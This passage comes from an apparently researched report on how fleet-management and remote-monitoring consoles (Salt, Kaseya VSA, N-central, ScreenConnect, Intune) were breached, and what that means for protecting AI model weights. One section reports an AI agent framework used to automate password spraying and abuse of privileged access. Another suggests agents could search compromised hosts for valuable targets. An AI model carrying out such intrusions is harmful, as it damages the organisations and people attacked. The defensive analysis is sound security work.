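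LineageOS said it had verified that the signing keys, the builds (the finished versions of the system) and the source code were unaffected. Dark Reading's *Attackers Exploit SaltStack Flaws to Compromise Open Source OS & Blogging Platform* (2020) reported that the keys were safe because LineageOS stored them entirely apart from its main infrastructure, and the builds because the project had paused them on 30 April, before the attack, over an unrelated problem. LineageOS briefly took all services offline while it set up the affected servers again.

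Ghost, which hosts blogs, used Salt to configure its servers across several data centres. Its engineers first suspected a network fault at their cloud provider, then investigated an unrelated attack on a customer's site. At 07:52 UTC, more than six hours after the first alarm, they established that programs disguised as Salt minions were mining cryptocurrency. By 09:15 they had cut all outside connections, removed the miner and taken the master offline, and customers' sites were loading normally.

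Ghost then caused an outage of its own when, at 11:44, its engineers installed untested firewall rules that stopped the servers from communicating with each other. It took an hour to fix. Although Ghost believed it had removed the miner completely, it went on to rebuild every server in its network and replace every key, password and certificate. An attacker who has had root on a machine may have left other programs there besides the ones that were found and removed.

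DigiCert came closest to serious harm. It issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and it also ran several public logs of certificates, which are meant to expose fraudulent ones. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log signs a promise to record it, and browsers check for that promise. On 3 May, DigiCert discovered that attackers had taken over the Salt master for one of its logs, CT2. The master controlled the server that held the log's signing key.

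Rowley (2020), a DigiCert executive, told browser makers and other log operators in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the attackers could have used the Salt master to retrieve the log's signing key. Rowley doubted that they had, because they had made their presence obvious and did not seem to realise what they had accessed. But DigiCert had no proof either way, so it assumed that they had the key and stopped the log from accepting new certificates that day.

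Other participants asked how a stranger could connect to a configuration server. Rowley answered that the log was very old and that its cloud provider had offered no private network when DigiCert built it, so Salt had required a public master. Matt Palmer asked whether the master had to be open to the entire internet and why a firewall could not have limited access to known addresses, but the discussion ended without an answer.

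The damage was limited to CT2. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) says that its three other logs and its certificate-issuing systems ran on completely separate infrastructure. It also says that DigiCert had planned to stop signing on CT2 on 1 May, the day before the attack, but postponed this after industry feedback.

Chrome's rules limited the consequences further. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome requires promises from more than one log, so a single log run carelessly or maliciously is not a catastrophe. Google could retire CT2 without breaking existing certificates, whereas rejecting the log outright would have made millions of them fail.

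DigiCert couldn't tell whether anyone had copied the log's key, but it could make the key worthless within weeks because the log system's designers had planned for a log to fail. An AI lab can't do the same with stolen model weights.

### Why root access produced mostly mining

The attackers had root on whole fleets and used it to earn small amounts of cryptocurrency. Most likely, they had automated everything and did not know, or much care, whose machines they had. Ghost attributes the first wave to Kinsing, a network of infected machines that had already spread miners through another kind of server software, so its operators only needed a new way in. Mining makes money on any computer, so they did not have to find out what each victim had worth stealing. Speed also mattered more than care because owners were about to install the fix.

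The miner was crude and set off alarms almost at once, because it switched off firewalls and stopped web servers and databases so that it could use all the computing power. Algolia lost control of more than 500 servers this way, under a fifth of its total. Algolia's *Salt Incident* says that a backdoor came with the miner and that staff needed seven hours to restart the last affected server. Spare servers took over most of the work, so few customers noticed.

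Mining also dominates the record partly because it is easy to notice. Every victim described here learned of the intrusion because something stopped working or the attackers were obvious. Someone who had used the same flaw to read a few files would not have been noticed in these ways. Segerdahl said the flaws had been in the code for at least five years, and since anyone can read Salt's source code, others may have found them earlier and kept quiet. F-Secure knew of no attacks when it published. CISA's *SaltStack Patches Critical Vulnerabilities in Salt* (2020), an alert dated 1 May, already mentions exploits in the wild, a day before the first intrusions that victims have described. None of this is evidence of earlier spying, but the victims' accounts could hardly rule it out.

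A spy would have started by finding out which organisation owned the master and what its minions did. The master is a good place to learn this because it holds the configuration files and the list of hosts. The spy might then have needed to run only one job on one minion. Segerdahl described a stealthier attacker who installs a backdoor and looks for a database worth stealing or an organisation worth extorting. Criminals extorted companies on a large scale the following year through Kaseya's remote monitoring platform.

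Quieter attackers arrived within days. *SaltStack CVE-2020-11651 and CVE-2020-11652 Attack*, a public log kept by a volunteer responder, taigrr (2020), records on the afternoon of 4 May the first worm that stole SSH keys. By the next evening it listed five unrelated attacks that copied databases, command histories or whole home folders. Some of the new attackers removed the miner so that the owner would have no reason to look further. The responder had at first given instructions for cleaning infected machines, but now told everyone to wipe them.

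According to the log, owners had to replace their keys as well as install the fix. An attacker who had already taken the master's key could keep sending commands to a patched master, which would treat them as legitimate.

Most victims said they had lost no data, but their evidence varies in strength. Ghost and Algolia relied largely on analysing the malware, which contained nothing for stealing data. That is weaker evidence about any other attackers who got in the same way. Xen Orchestra went further and compared complete copies of its disks from before, during and after the attack. This can show that nobody altered a file, but a file can be read without being changed. Its network traffic was more useful evidence on theft, as it stayed close to zero because the miner had shut down the web servers.

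The master's own records would not have shown conclusively whether it had been attacked. F-Secure found no reliable log evidence of an attack. It advised owners to check the master's saved copies of the jobs it had published, but warned that finding nothing suspicious there did not rule out an attack.

### Newer flaws in Salt and Ansible

The Salt Project has announced fixes for about 40 more flaws since the two in May 2020. Three critical ones followed that November, and ten more in February 2021. Salt Project's *Salt security advisory release* (June 2025) covers 11, with severities from low to critical. A November notice with the same title adds two milder ones. The length of the list may partly reflect closer scrutiny after 2020, so it is weak evidence about whether Salt is worse than its competitors.

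Two of the recent flaws could let one host attack others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1899* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in the June 2025 release, that might have let someone with one minion's key run jobs on other minions. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes another, in which a malicious minion could use an older message format to avoid newer security checks and pose as a different minion. It records no known attacks as of late January 2026.

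Unlike the 2020 pair, neither flaw can be exploited by just anyone on the internet, but both matter a good deal for protecting something valuable. Each adds attack paths between hosts that share a master. If a lab managed its test machines and the servers that load its model weights from one master, an intruder on a neglected test machine might have a path to the weights. DigiCert's separate infrastructure for each log looks like the right precedent, though it means maintaining more masters.

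Ansible's recent flaws are mostly in the controller and the web services around it, where credentials are stored. The most serious, CVE-2026-12564, scores 9.6 out of 10. Action1's *CVE-2026-12564* explains that it affects the plug-in the controller uses to fetch secrets from HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys. A user with permission to create credentials could make the controller send its own identity token to an outside address. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-12564*, the token gives access to the controller's database password and secret key. The controller encrypts its stored credentials with that key, so an attacker with both could probably read them all.

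An attacker needs an account with a particular permission to use this flaw, so it is much harder to exploit than Salt's 2020 flaws. But the controller's main selling point is that staff can use credentials without seeing them, and this flaw could give a limited user all of those credentials. The lab would therefore have to count everyone who can create a credential as controlling the fleet in its control graph.

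Two other flaws involve user accounts. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:13508* (2026), an advisory from 5 May 2026, covers 11 flaws. Mondoo reproduces the advisory's description of one as account hijacking through "unverified email linking". GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-9909* (2026) describes a flaw in the gateway through which users reach the platform. An administrator who was malicious, or had been tricked by an attacker, could set up a misleading route that captured other users' credentials. The administrator might then keep access even after their permissions were removed.

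On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and build systems around the world downloaded them automatically. Salt Project's *Supply Chain Incident* (2026) says that Salt's code repository was among those affected. The project replaced all its secrets, including the certificates it uses to sign Salt for Apple computers. It also removed secrets from its nightly builds and pinned each third-party build step to an exact version, so that outside updates could no longer enter unnoticed. The notice calls the replacements a precaution, but the project's list of security notices describes the certificates as "compromised".

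OpenAI reported that an automated process for signing its Mac applications, including the ChatGPT desktop program, had downloaded and run one of the malicious versions of the same library. The process had access to a signing certificate, but OpenAI concluded from the timing that the attackers had probably not obtained it.

With Salt's certificates, an attacker could have signed a malicious version of the program that Apple computers would accept as genuine. Most minions run on Linux, so the immediate danger to server fleets was smaller than it might seem. But code from Salt's repository reaches every organisation that installs Salt. Even those that carefully review their own changes could miss a malicious line in the program, because it would not appear in the text files their engineers read.

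## Remote monitoring platforms and the Kaseya VSA attack of 2021

Small businesses such as dental practices and law firms usually employ nobody who can run a fleet management system, so they hire a managed service provider. The provider's staff manage clients' computers through a remote monitoring platform, often with a single console for all clients. In July 2021, criminals took over about 60 Kaseya VSA consoles and used them to encrypt computers at up to 1,500 businesses.

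### One console, many clients

The provider installs an agent on each of a client's computers. The agent periodically connects to the provider's server over the internet to check for tasks. Because the agent opens the connection, the client's firewall treats it as ordinary outgoing traffic, and the provider can manage a laptop in a hotel as easily as one in the office.

The server keeps a queue of jobs for each host. A technician who wants to install a printer driver on 200 computers selects the computers and a script, and the server adds the job to each computer's queue. Each agent collects the job the next time it contacts the server, runs the script as SYSTEM and sends back the result. If a computer is off, its agent collects the job when somebody turns it on, so a malicious job can keep spreading for hours after the attacker has left. Most platforms also let the technician see a host's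 screen and use its mouse and keyboard, often without anyone at the host having to agree.

*Report DIVD-2021-00002* (Janssen, 2021) describes one such platform, VSA, made by the Miami company Kaseya. Staff can use it for almost any administrative task, including installing software, adding users and creating backups. VSA is technically similar to Salt, but unrelated companies share its console. A provider with 40 clients of 50 computers each has 2,000 hosts behind one login page, and an attacker who wants to reach all 40 companies only has to break into the provider.

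Clients can do little about this, because even if they choose good passwords and install every update, their computers still run whatever the provider's server sends them. In a control graph, the provider's console has an arrow to every host at every client. Suppose the invented lab hired a provider with 50 technicians to look after its administrators' laptops. The number of people who can reach the weights would rise from 116 to 166, and the lab would not have hired or vetted any of the extra 50. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, as assumed before, the chance that at least one of them is compromised would rise from 69% to 81%.

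Providers can fairly reply that most small businesses would be worse off on their own. But sharing a provider also means that one breach can hit all of them at once. Suppose each of the 40 clients would have a 2% chance of a serious breach per year if it ran its own IT, and the provider cuts this to 1%. The expected number of breaches falls from 0.8 a year to 0.4. If every breach comes through the shared console, though, there is a 1% chance each year that all 40 clients go down in the same hour, and the team they would normally call for help would have just lost its own tools.

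### Seven flaws in VSA

Wietse Boonstra, who worked with the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), found six flaws in VSA on 23 March 2021 and a seventh on 2 April. DIVD's volunteers look for security flaws and warn the people exposed to them. *Kaseya Full Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2022) lists all seven flaws, including one that let attackers upload files to the server without logging in and one that let them bypass the second step of a two-step login.

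CVE-2021-30116, which scored 10 out of 10 for severity, was the vulnerability that later mattered most. It caused the agent download page to leak credentials to visitors who had not logged in.

DIVD contacted Kaseya on 6 April and published nothing about the flaws. The number of organisations exposed justified both decisions. A scan on 8 April found 1,799 vulnerable servers on the internet, many belonging to providers with long client lists. According to Janssen, Kaseya responded promptly and cooperatively. It held a video call with DIVD the next day, and within a week its chief technology officer, Dan Timpson, wrote that technicians were working on a patch.

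Kaseya then released the fixes in stages. Versions released by 20 May fixed four of the seven flaws, but the credential leak and two others took longer. On 26 June, Kaseya fixed the leak in the version it hosted for customers in its own cloud, but customers who ran VSA on their own servers were still waiting for the fix on 2 July.

Updating the hosted version first makes some sense, since the vendor can watch the result and reverse the update if something breaks. In this case, it meant that the servers still exposed were the ones Kaseya could not patch or switch off itself.

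### The false hot-fix

REvil, a gang that encrypted victims' files and sold them the key, attacked on 2 July, the Friday before the American Independence Day weekend, when many IT departments were short of staff. The gang used the credential leak to gain partial access to customers' VSA servers, then used other flaws to run commands on them. It is unclear how the gang learned of the leak, but someone may have found it independently, as Boonstra had.

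The attackers then used VSA much as an administrator would, queuing a job called "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix" for the hosts that each server managed. Each host's agent collected the job and ran it as SYSTEM, which encrypted the host's files. A technician who saw the name in a job list could easily have mistaken it for a routine update.

The job placed its files in the agent's working folder. Kaseya had instructed customers to exempt that folder from antivirus scanning, because antivirus programs often mistake a management agent's scripts for malware. As a result, many scanners did not check the ransomware files. The job also turned off several protections in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, before it began encrypting.

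It is unclear how much the exemption contributed. A program with SYSTEM rights can disable many scanners anyway, so on hosts that relied on Defender the exemption may only have saved the attackers some work. It probably mattered more on hosts with another antivirus product that the job did not try to disable. Without the exemption, however, the scanner may block the provider's own jobs.

The attack affected companies with no direct connection to Kaseya. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, closed most of its roughly 800 shops because its tills had stopped working. A supplier that looked after the tills was a VSA customer.

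Kaseya switched off its hosted service the same day, although it had no evidence of an attack on any hosted customer, and told customers who ran their own VSA servers to turn them off. It also called in DIVD's researchers, who already had the tools to find those servers. Their scans returned a customer number for each server, so Kaseya could match addresses to customers and tell each one which machine to turn off. Janssen reports that the number of VSA servers reachable from the internet fell from more than 2,000 to 140 within 48 hours. The number in the Netherlands had fallen to zero by Sunday afternoon.

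That was a much better result than in the previous year, when, according to Ghost, SaltStack did not use a similar list in the way F-Secure had suggested. Kaseya released the patch for customers' own servers on 11 July, nine days after the attack, and began restoring the hosted service the same day. Later that month it obtained a key that could decrypt the victims' files.

### Sixty providers or a million machines

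REvil claimed to have infected more than a million systems and demanded $70 million for a key to decrypt them all. Kaseya reported that the attack affected about 60 of its direct customers, many of them service providers, and up to 1,500 downstream businesses. Kaseya had an interest in reporting a low number, but the security firm Huntress, which was helping some of the providers, separately counted about 30 affected providers and well over 1,000 encrypted businesses, which is reasonably consistent with Kaseya's account.

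Nobody has confirmed REvil's claim of a million infected computers. If it were right, there would have been an average of about 670 infected computers at each of the 1,500 businesses, most of which were small. At 20 to 30 computers each, the total would be between 30,000 and 45,000. That range is a guess, since no complete count exists, but it is much more plausible than REvil's number.

Janssen's phrase "potentially millions of victims" refers to everyone whose computers the 2,000 or more exposed servers could reach. REvil used about 3% of those servers. The gang may have prepared attacks on only some of them, or the shutdown may have protected many of the rest, and the published counts are consistent with either explanation.

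Even by the confirmed count, the attack reached 1,500 businesses through 60 Kaseya customers, an average of 25 per customer. The attackers did not have to break into each business separately, because they could reach it through the customer's VSA console.

### N-central and the 33 flaws of November 2026

Many service providers also use N-central, a platform made by N-able. Alspach (2026), in *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation*, reported attacks through one flaw in August, for which N-able issued an emergency fix within 24 hours of discovering the impact. In September the company patched another flaw after researchers noticed unusual activity in a recently patched N-able environment, as Jones (2026) reported in *N-able issues patch for zero-day flaw*. The largest disclosure came in November. It was the fourth N-central emergency of the year, according to Bailey (2026) in *N-able N-central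 Able2Shell*.

At 04:14 UTC on 9 November, late on Sunday evening in America, the independent researcher Sean Bales published 33 flaws in N-able's N-central, along with working attack code, without having told the company about any of them. Bales had combined the flaws into four chains, each of which let an attacker run commands on the N-central server (Mascellino, 2026, *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public*). One chain needed no login, which made it a more urgent problem for servers on the open internet than the total number of flaws.

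N-able took its hosted service offline that day and advised customers with their own servers to do the same. Bailey dates the shutdown to 15:15 UTC, 11 hours after publication. But GreyNoise's *N-able N-central Exploitation Activity 2026* (2026) treats 15:15 as when N-able said it had seen no attacks, and notes that the company never published the exact shutdown time.

The first hotfix came out on 10 November. About 41 hours after Bales's disclosure, N-able published records of the seven flaws it fixed. These included the flaws that attackers could exploit without logging in, according to Arghire (2026) in *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches*. Hosted customers were back online by 11 November, but the hotfix disabled remote control, one of N-central's main functions.

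Attackers had started trying to break in before the hotfix arrived. The security firm watchTowr saw attempts overnight against its decoys, which are fake N-central servers set up to attract intruders. Previdian, another security firm, had seen none on its decoys by Monday, and GreyNoise saw its first after 62 hours. Each firm sees only the attackers who find its own decoys, so the earliest sighting is the best guide to when attempts began. These sightings don't show when someone first broke into a real customer's server. N-able said on Monday evening that it had no sign that this had happened.

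The first intruder to break into one of GreyNoise's N-central decoys tried the published login bypass, which failed, and then logged in with the factory password, which GreyNoise had deliberately left on some of the decoys. From there, the intruder needed only one of the published flaws to run commands on the server, then searched the settings for keys to AI services and copied the server's database. Changing the factory password would have stopped this attack.

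At 03:58 UTC on 12 November, less than two days after the hotfix, Bales published another chain of flaws, called 4EverAble2Shell. If an older programming interface was enabled, the chain gave an attacker root on the server without a login, even with the hotfix installed. Arghire's *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication* (2026) reports that attackers were using it within hours. N-able removed the old interface in its next hotfix, on 16 November, which also fixed 17 more flaws.

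The attacks continued after that. ThreatRoundup's *N-central's 4EverAble2Shell Drew a Crowd* (2026) summarises observations by the research group Huntback, whose decoys recorded new and apparently unrelated attackers on most days until 2 December. Most only noted which servers responded, but several installed cryptocurrency miners, as in the Salt attacks. One installed a program for controlling the server by hand, and others looked for passwords, access keys and GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

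The attackers who searched for GPUs may have wanted only computing power to use or sell. Still, some of these attackers found out what their victims owned, which the first Salt miners of 2020 did not try to do. An intruder who lists the hardware and keys reachable through a console is better able to notice that one of the console's clients is an AI company.

### Publish at once or report in private

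Bales told *Infosecurity Magazine* that publication makes vendors safer by forcing them to fix problems as fast as possible. N-able's chief executive, John Pagliuca, answered that releasing attack code before customers can act "hands attackers a head start". N-able (2026) calls the flaws "not responsibly disclosed".

The Kaseya case gives Bales's side some support. DIVD reported the flaws in Kaseya's software privately, and 87 days later the worst of them was still unpatched on customers' own servers. N-able fixed its most urgent flaws in less than two days. A common compromise is to report privately and publish after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. DIVD's 90 days would have ended on 5 July, three days after the attack.

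But N-able patched quickly partly by removing features, and it had to issue another hotfix within a week. Attackers had working code before the product's owners had a patch, and the first known attempts came overnight. Kaseya's customers had almost three months in which no known attacker used the leak, even though few of them knew they were in danger. The private report gave Kaseya time, and Kaseya used much of it to fix other flaws first. This seems to support tighter deadlines, with flaws that need no login fixed first, more than it supports publishing attack code without warning.

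### ScreenConnect and a forgotten add-on

On 11 November, while N-able's customers were installing the first hotfix, an intruder was sending commands through several ScreenConnect consoles. Service providers use ScreenConnect, a remote access product from ConnectWise, to open a host's screen or run commands on it. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports Huntress's finding that the intruder reached at least 288 computers at 48 organisations, about a third of them in the first 10 minutes and all within about 90 minutes.

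The intruder installed the rogue clients and relays named in the title of Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays*. ConnectWise calls its agent a client, and each rogue client was a genuine copy that reported to a server the attacker controlled. In an early count, Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* links 47 of the organisations to at least six service providers. That is about eight client organisations per provider, with six computers at each.

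ConnectWise found no evidence of a flaw in ScreenConnect itself or of a break-in at the company. Huntress traced the attack to RMM+, an extension from an independent developer that lets other programs operate ScreenConnect without a person at the console. According to Huntress, the extension bypasses ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and multi-step login and relies on one shared key. In two versions that key was blank by default, so the extension could accept requests without a key.

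A provider with excellent passwords, a strict login process and few administrators could therefore still have lost control of its console. Most of the installations Huntress examined looked legitimate, "usually added for a project and left in place". Perez describes forgotten automated accounts in Intune in almost the same way. A map that shows only the people who can log in would omit both these installations and the automated accounts.

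The rogue clients also made recovery harder. The malware, which Huntress named SCKit, stopped the real client and replaced it with the attacker's copy, so that the machine "still looks normal". A provider that regained its own console would have had to find and remove the attacker's clients on each host, because those clients connected to a different server. ConnectWise disabled RMM+ and four other extensions in about 400 customers' environments. This closed the attacker's entry route but could not remove clients already installed.

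SCKit also contained code for stealing a technician's login session from an infected host and using it to reach other clients' machines. If this had worked, the attack could have spread from one provider to the next without further effort. Huntress found that the attempt had failed in every log it had checked by then. Microsoft researchers Patil and Jasmin (2026) also identify technicians' sessions as a target in *SCKit abuses ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions*.

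A separate campaign did move from a host to a technician's computer. It used a flaw in ScreenConnect's file transfer, CVE-2026-84869, which ConnectWise had fixed in September. Huntress confirmed in a post about the flaw that attackers had used it against service providers' technicians. ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026) reports that between 20 October and 16 November, attackers joined support sessions as guests at 42 providers, sent about 688,000 requests to run a file, and waited for a technician to connect. When one did, on 12 November, the attackers installed a rogue client on the technician's computer within about nine seconds.

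In the control graph, arrows normally run from the technician to the client's computer. The flaw added an arrow in the opposite direction, from any machine in a support session to the technician connected to it, and so potentially to all of the provider's other clients. The central rule of Microsoft's tiers forbids this. Updating the ScreenConnect server did not remove the arrow, because the flaw was in the program on the technician's own computer, and Huntress found technicians with old versions weeks after the fix.

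### The AI agent in the ConnectWise attack

About a month before the SCKit attack, ConnectWise had dealt with another attack. Microsoft later attributed it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to Otto, Microsoft found that the group had used an AI framework called ARTEX to automate password spraying (trying a few likely passwords on many accounts) and to exploit privileged access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Compromising a provider that administers its clients' cloud accounts gives an attacker similar reach to compromising one that manages their computers, even if the provider has no agent installed.

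Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that Microsoft found that an AI agent drove the attack. It describes Huntress' own data as consistent with that finding and as showing that an operator steered scripted tools.

The two companies don't contradict each other, but Huntress's evidence for the AI agent is weaker than it may seem, because ordinary scripts, with a person choosing the next step, could leave very similar traces. Microsoft was more specific, naming both the framework and the tasks the group automated. Huntress also describes a person as being involved, so it would be wrong to conclude that an AI agent chose ConnectWise and carried out the whole attack alone. None of this shows that AI was behind the SCKit attack, which neither Huntress nor ConnectWise had attributed to anyone when Otto wrote.

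An AI agent could help an attacker most after the attacker has taken control of the console. An attacker who spends ten minutes inspecting each of 288 hosts needs 48 hours. Using AI agents to inspect them quickly would make it practical to search for the one valuable host, instead of running the same miner or ransomware on all of them. Someone stealing model weights would need to do this kind of search.

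### Days and hours of warning

| Flaw | When the details became public | First reported attacks | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya VSA, credential leak | After the attack | 2 July 2021, 87 days after DIVD's private report | Hosted service: 26 June. Customers' own servers: 11 July |
| N-central, first 33 flaws | 9 November 2026, 04:14 UTC | Attempts on decoys overnight | 10 November, for the most urgent seven |
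| N-central, 4EverAble2Shell | 12 November 2026, 03:58 UTC | Within hours | 16 November |
| ScreenConnect, RMM+ extension | After the attack | 11 November 2026 | ConnectWise disabled the extension |

Salt's users had about three days between the public advisory and the first wave of attacks, and a patch was available throughout. N-central customers on 12 November had a few hours and no patch. This is partly because attack code had been published for N-central, whereas F-Secure withheld its code for Salt, so these few incidents are weak evidence of a general trend. They are also among the worst of their kind, since a flaw that nobody attacks for a year doesn't make the news.

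Whether or not there is a trend, in all four cases in the table, attacks or attempted attacks began before at least some customers could get a fix. Quick patching could not protect those customers. They could make the console harder to reach from the internet, which is awkward when agents have to contact it from anywhere, or turn it off.

### When to switch a console off

Turning off a console costs something every day. Technicians can't install updates or see which machines are failing, and someone may have to visit the client to fix a problem that normally takes five minutes. Suppose a day without the console costs a provider and its clients $2,000, and a takeover would cost them $1 million. Both figures are invented. If *q* is the chance of a takeover per day with the console on, *c* the daily cost of having it off and *L* the loss from a takeover, switching it off is worthwhile when

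*q* > *c* / *L*

which here means a chance above 0.2% per day. On 2 July 2021, REvil took over about 3% of the exposed VSA servers. That would have justified the full nine days without a console, which on these figures cost $18,000, or 1.8% of the loss from a takeover. The same sum argues against a shutdown for every worrying headline, since most flaws don't carry anything like a 3% chance of a takeover before the fix.

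The disruption depends on how long the shutdown lasts and which functions return afterwards. N-able's hosted service was offline for about two days at most. But Reyes (2026), in *N-able Ships N-central 2026.4 HF3 With 17 Flaw Fixes*, reports that remote control and the connection to Intune were still blocked on 17 November, more than a week after the disclosure. Every customer also had to upgrade every agent, and the probes that monitor devices without agents, because an attacker could impersonate agents and probes running old versions. For a provider with thousands of hosts, these upgrades may well have been more work than dealing with the outage.

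N-able reduced the damage by keeping a separate web service running, through which customers could still install updates and run scripts, as Bailey notes. This was sensible, since the published flaws were in the N-central server, but it meant that the shutdown removed only one of the ways to control those hosts. An organisation that turns off a console in an emergency has to know what other systems can send commands to the same machines.

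Vendors can respond to security problems much faster when they host the consoles themselves. N-able could switch off and patch its hosted servers, and ConnectWise could disable an extension for hundreds of customers. Kaseya had to persuade the owners of about 2,000 servers to act on a holiday weekend, and 140 servers were still reachable two days later. However, the ScreenConnect consoles that SCKit's operator compromised were hosted, and a vendor that can change every customer's console at once is a valuable target.

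A shutdown comes too late for the first victims and mainly protects those the attacker hasn't reached yet. SCKit's operator had reached almost 100 computers in 10 minutes, less time than most companies would need to get the right people on a call. A shutdown works better if the person on duty already has permission to order it, and if the organisation has practised working without the console, so that nobody hesitates over what might break.

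The threshold is much lower when the console can reach model weights. If a lab values its weights at $100 million and a day without the console at $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.02% per day, or about 7% per year. A lab that thought its console's ordinary risk was higher than this would do better to keep it off and start it only for planned work. That would be unusual for an office's computers, but may be less so for a small group of servers that rarely change. The main difficulty is that hosts don't get security updates while the console is off, so the lab would need to start it often enough to install them.

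## Device management consoles and the Stryker wipe of 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of devices, including employees' own phones, at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. They seem to have logged in to Microsoft Intune as an administrator and used its remote wipe function, which is meant for lost and stolen devices. The intruders who took over Salt, VSA and N-central servers had instead exploited flaws in the software.

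### How device management works

An organisation must enrol a device before it can manage it. For example, when a new employee signs in to a laptop with a work account, the laptop registers with Intune. Windows, iOS and Android each include a program that then carries out the organisation's commands. Intune can also install its own agent on computers to run scripts.

Administrators then assign policies, applications and scripts to groups of users or devices. A policy might require an encrypted disk or a longer passcode. Applications install automatically on every device in the group, and scripts run on every computer, as SYSTEM if necessary. A remote wipe returns a device to its factory state, so a thief gets only the hardware. A device that is switched off is wiped when it next goes online.

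Organisations can enrol employees' own phones in the same way. They can also use a lighter form that Microsoft calls mobile application management, which protects company data inside particular apps without requiring enrolment.

Microsoft's older product, Configuration Manager, does similar work from a server on the organisation's own network.

| | Intune | Configuration Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Where the console runs | Microsoft's cloud | The organisation's own server |
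| Where administrators' accounts are | Entra ID | Active Directory |
| What it manages | Phones, laptops, desktops, virtual PCs | Desktops, laptops, Windows servers |
| What an attacker usually needs | An administrator's login and a web browser | Access to the internal network, plus an administrator's login or control of the server |

Intune's console is a website, so a stolen login can work from any country unless the organisation limits where its administrators can log in. An attacker usually has to break into the network before they can misuse Configuration Manager.

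Many organisations connect the two products through co-management and tenant attach. Administrators can then see on-premises devices in Intune's web console and run some actions on them. In a control graph, this adds arrows from Entra ID to machines that used to depend only on Active Directory.

An intruder who controls an organisation's Active Directory can also take over Intune if the organisation copies its Active Directory accounts to Entra ID and makes one of them an Intune administrator. For this reason, *Insights*, a post for Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, recommends that administrators use accounts that exist only in the cloud (Piazza, Goldstrom and Elovitz, 2026).

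### What a console can take from an administrator's laptop

Both products can run code as SYSTEM on any computer they manage. On an administrator's laptop, that code can get at SSH keys, saved passwords and browser sessions. After a login, the identity provider gives the browser a token, a piece of data showing that the user has logged in. Anyone who copies the token can often use the session from another computer until it expires. A hardware security key doesn't prevent this, because it protects the login and the token is stolen afterwards.

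Piazza and colleagues recommend that sessions in administrative consoles last less than an hour and that each token work only on the device that received it. Both measures make a copied token less useful. But someone who controls an administrator's laptop can act from it while the administrator is logged in, without copying a token.

In the invented lab, this is the path from device management through an administrator's laptop to the configuration server and the weights. Intune and Configuration Manager would rarely manage the cluster hosts directly, since most such servers run Linux.

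### The morning of 11 March

Stryker has about 56,000 employees and sells implants, surgical tools and hospital beds. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites a source who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers sent the wipe commands between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC. That was the middle of the night at headquarters in Michigan and the start of the day in Ireland, where Stryker has its largest operations outside the United States.

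Stryker sent more than 5,000 Irish workers home, journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2026), reported the same day. Staff used WhatsApp to find out when they could return. Some devices showed login pages with the logo of Handala, a hacking group that used Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack. Callers to the press office in Michigan reached a recording about a "building emergency".

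Managers told employees to immediately remove Intune's app, Microsoft Teams and the company's VPN software from their devices, according to SecureWorld's *Iran-Linked Hacktivist Group Hits Stryker in Destructive Wiper Attack*. The order was sensible, if desperate, because employees whose devices had not yet been wiped could still disconnect them from the console by hand.

In its *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker confirmed that a cyberattack had disrupted its "Microsoft environment" worldwide, along with order processing, manufacturing and shipping. It said its medical products were safe and that it had found no malware or ransomware. In its updates from 12 March onwards, it did not mention Intune or say how many devices it had lost.

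The account of the wipe itself comes from anonymous sources. A source whom Krebs described as trusted and familiar with the attack said the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send a remote wipe to all connected devices. BleepingComputer's source added that they had taken over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator. The two sources could be the same person, so they are weaker evidence than two independent witnesses would be. But the instruction to remove Intune supports this account, as does a government alert issued a week later, to which Stryker contributed.

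### Phones, implants and four weeks of recovery

One employee told the *Irish Examiner* that everyone with Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents. That is probably too broad, since a phone can have Outlook without being enrolled. But Forrester's *From Operating Rooms To iPhones* describes posts by people who said they worked for Stryker and had lost photos, financial records, password managers and the apps that generate login codes. Losing those apps may also have slowed the recovery, because employees can't easily get back into the systems that need repair without a login code.

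The damage soon reached hospitals. A worker at a large American university medical system told Krebs that it could not order the surgical supplies it normally got from Stryker. Stryker later said that some operations with personalised implants, planned for the week of 16 March, had been rescheduled because of shipping delays. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Britain's National Health Service had set up an interim ordering system. More than a week after the attack, an employee at one of the six sites in Cork said production there was still down, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stryker hack impact deepens as Cork facilities struggle to restore systems*.

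Some parts of the company were unaffected because they ran elsewhere. Stryker said its hospital communication products on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working. One of them, Vocera Ease, relied on Entra ID for logins, but Stryker said the attack had not involved that component. Vocera Ease may have used a separate tenant, though Stryker didn't explain.

On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker told investors that it was fully operational. MedTech Dive reported that the company expected a material effect on its first-quarter results but kept its forecast for the year. Newmarker (2026) reported in *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* that the results missed analysts' expectations and that the chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said the incident had "meaningfully impacted" growth.

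A company of Stryker's size could absorb this. It still took four weeks to undo what the attackers had apparently ordered in three hours.

### 80,000 devices or 200,000

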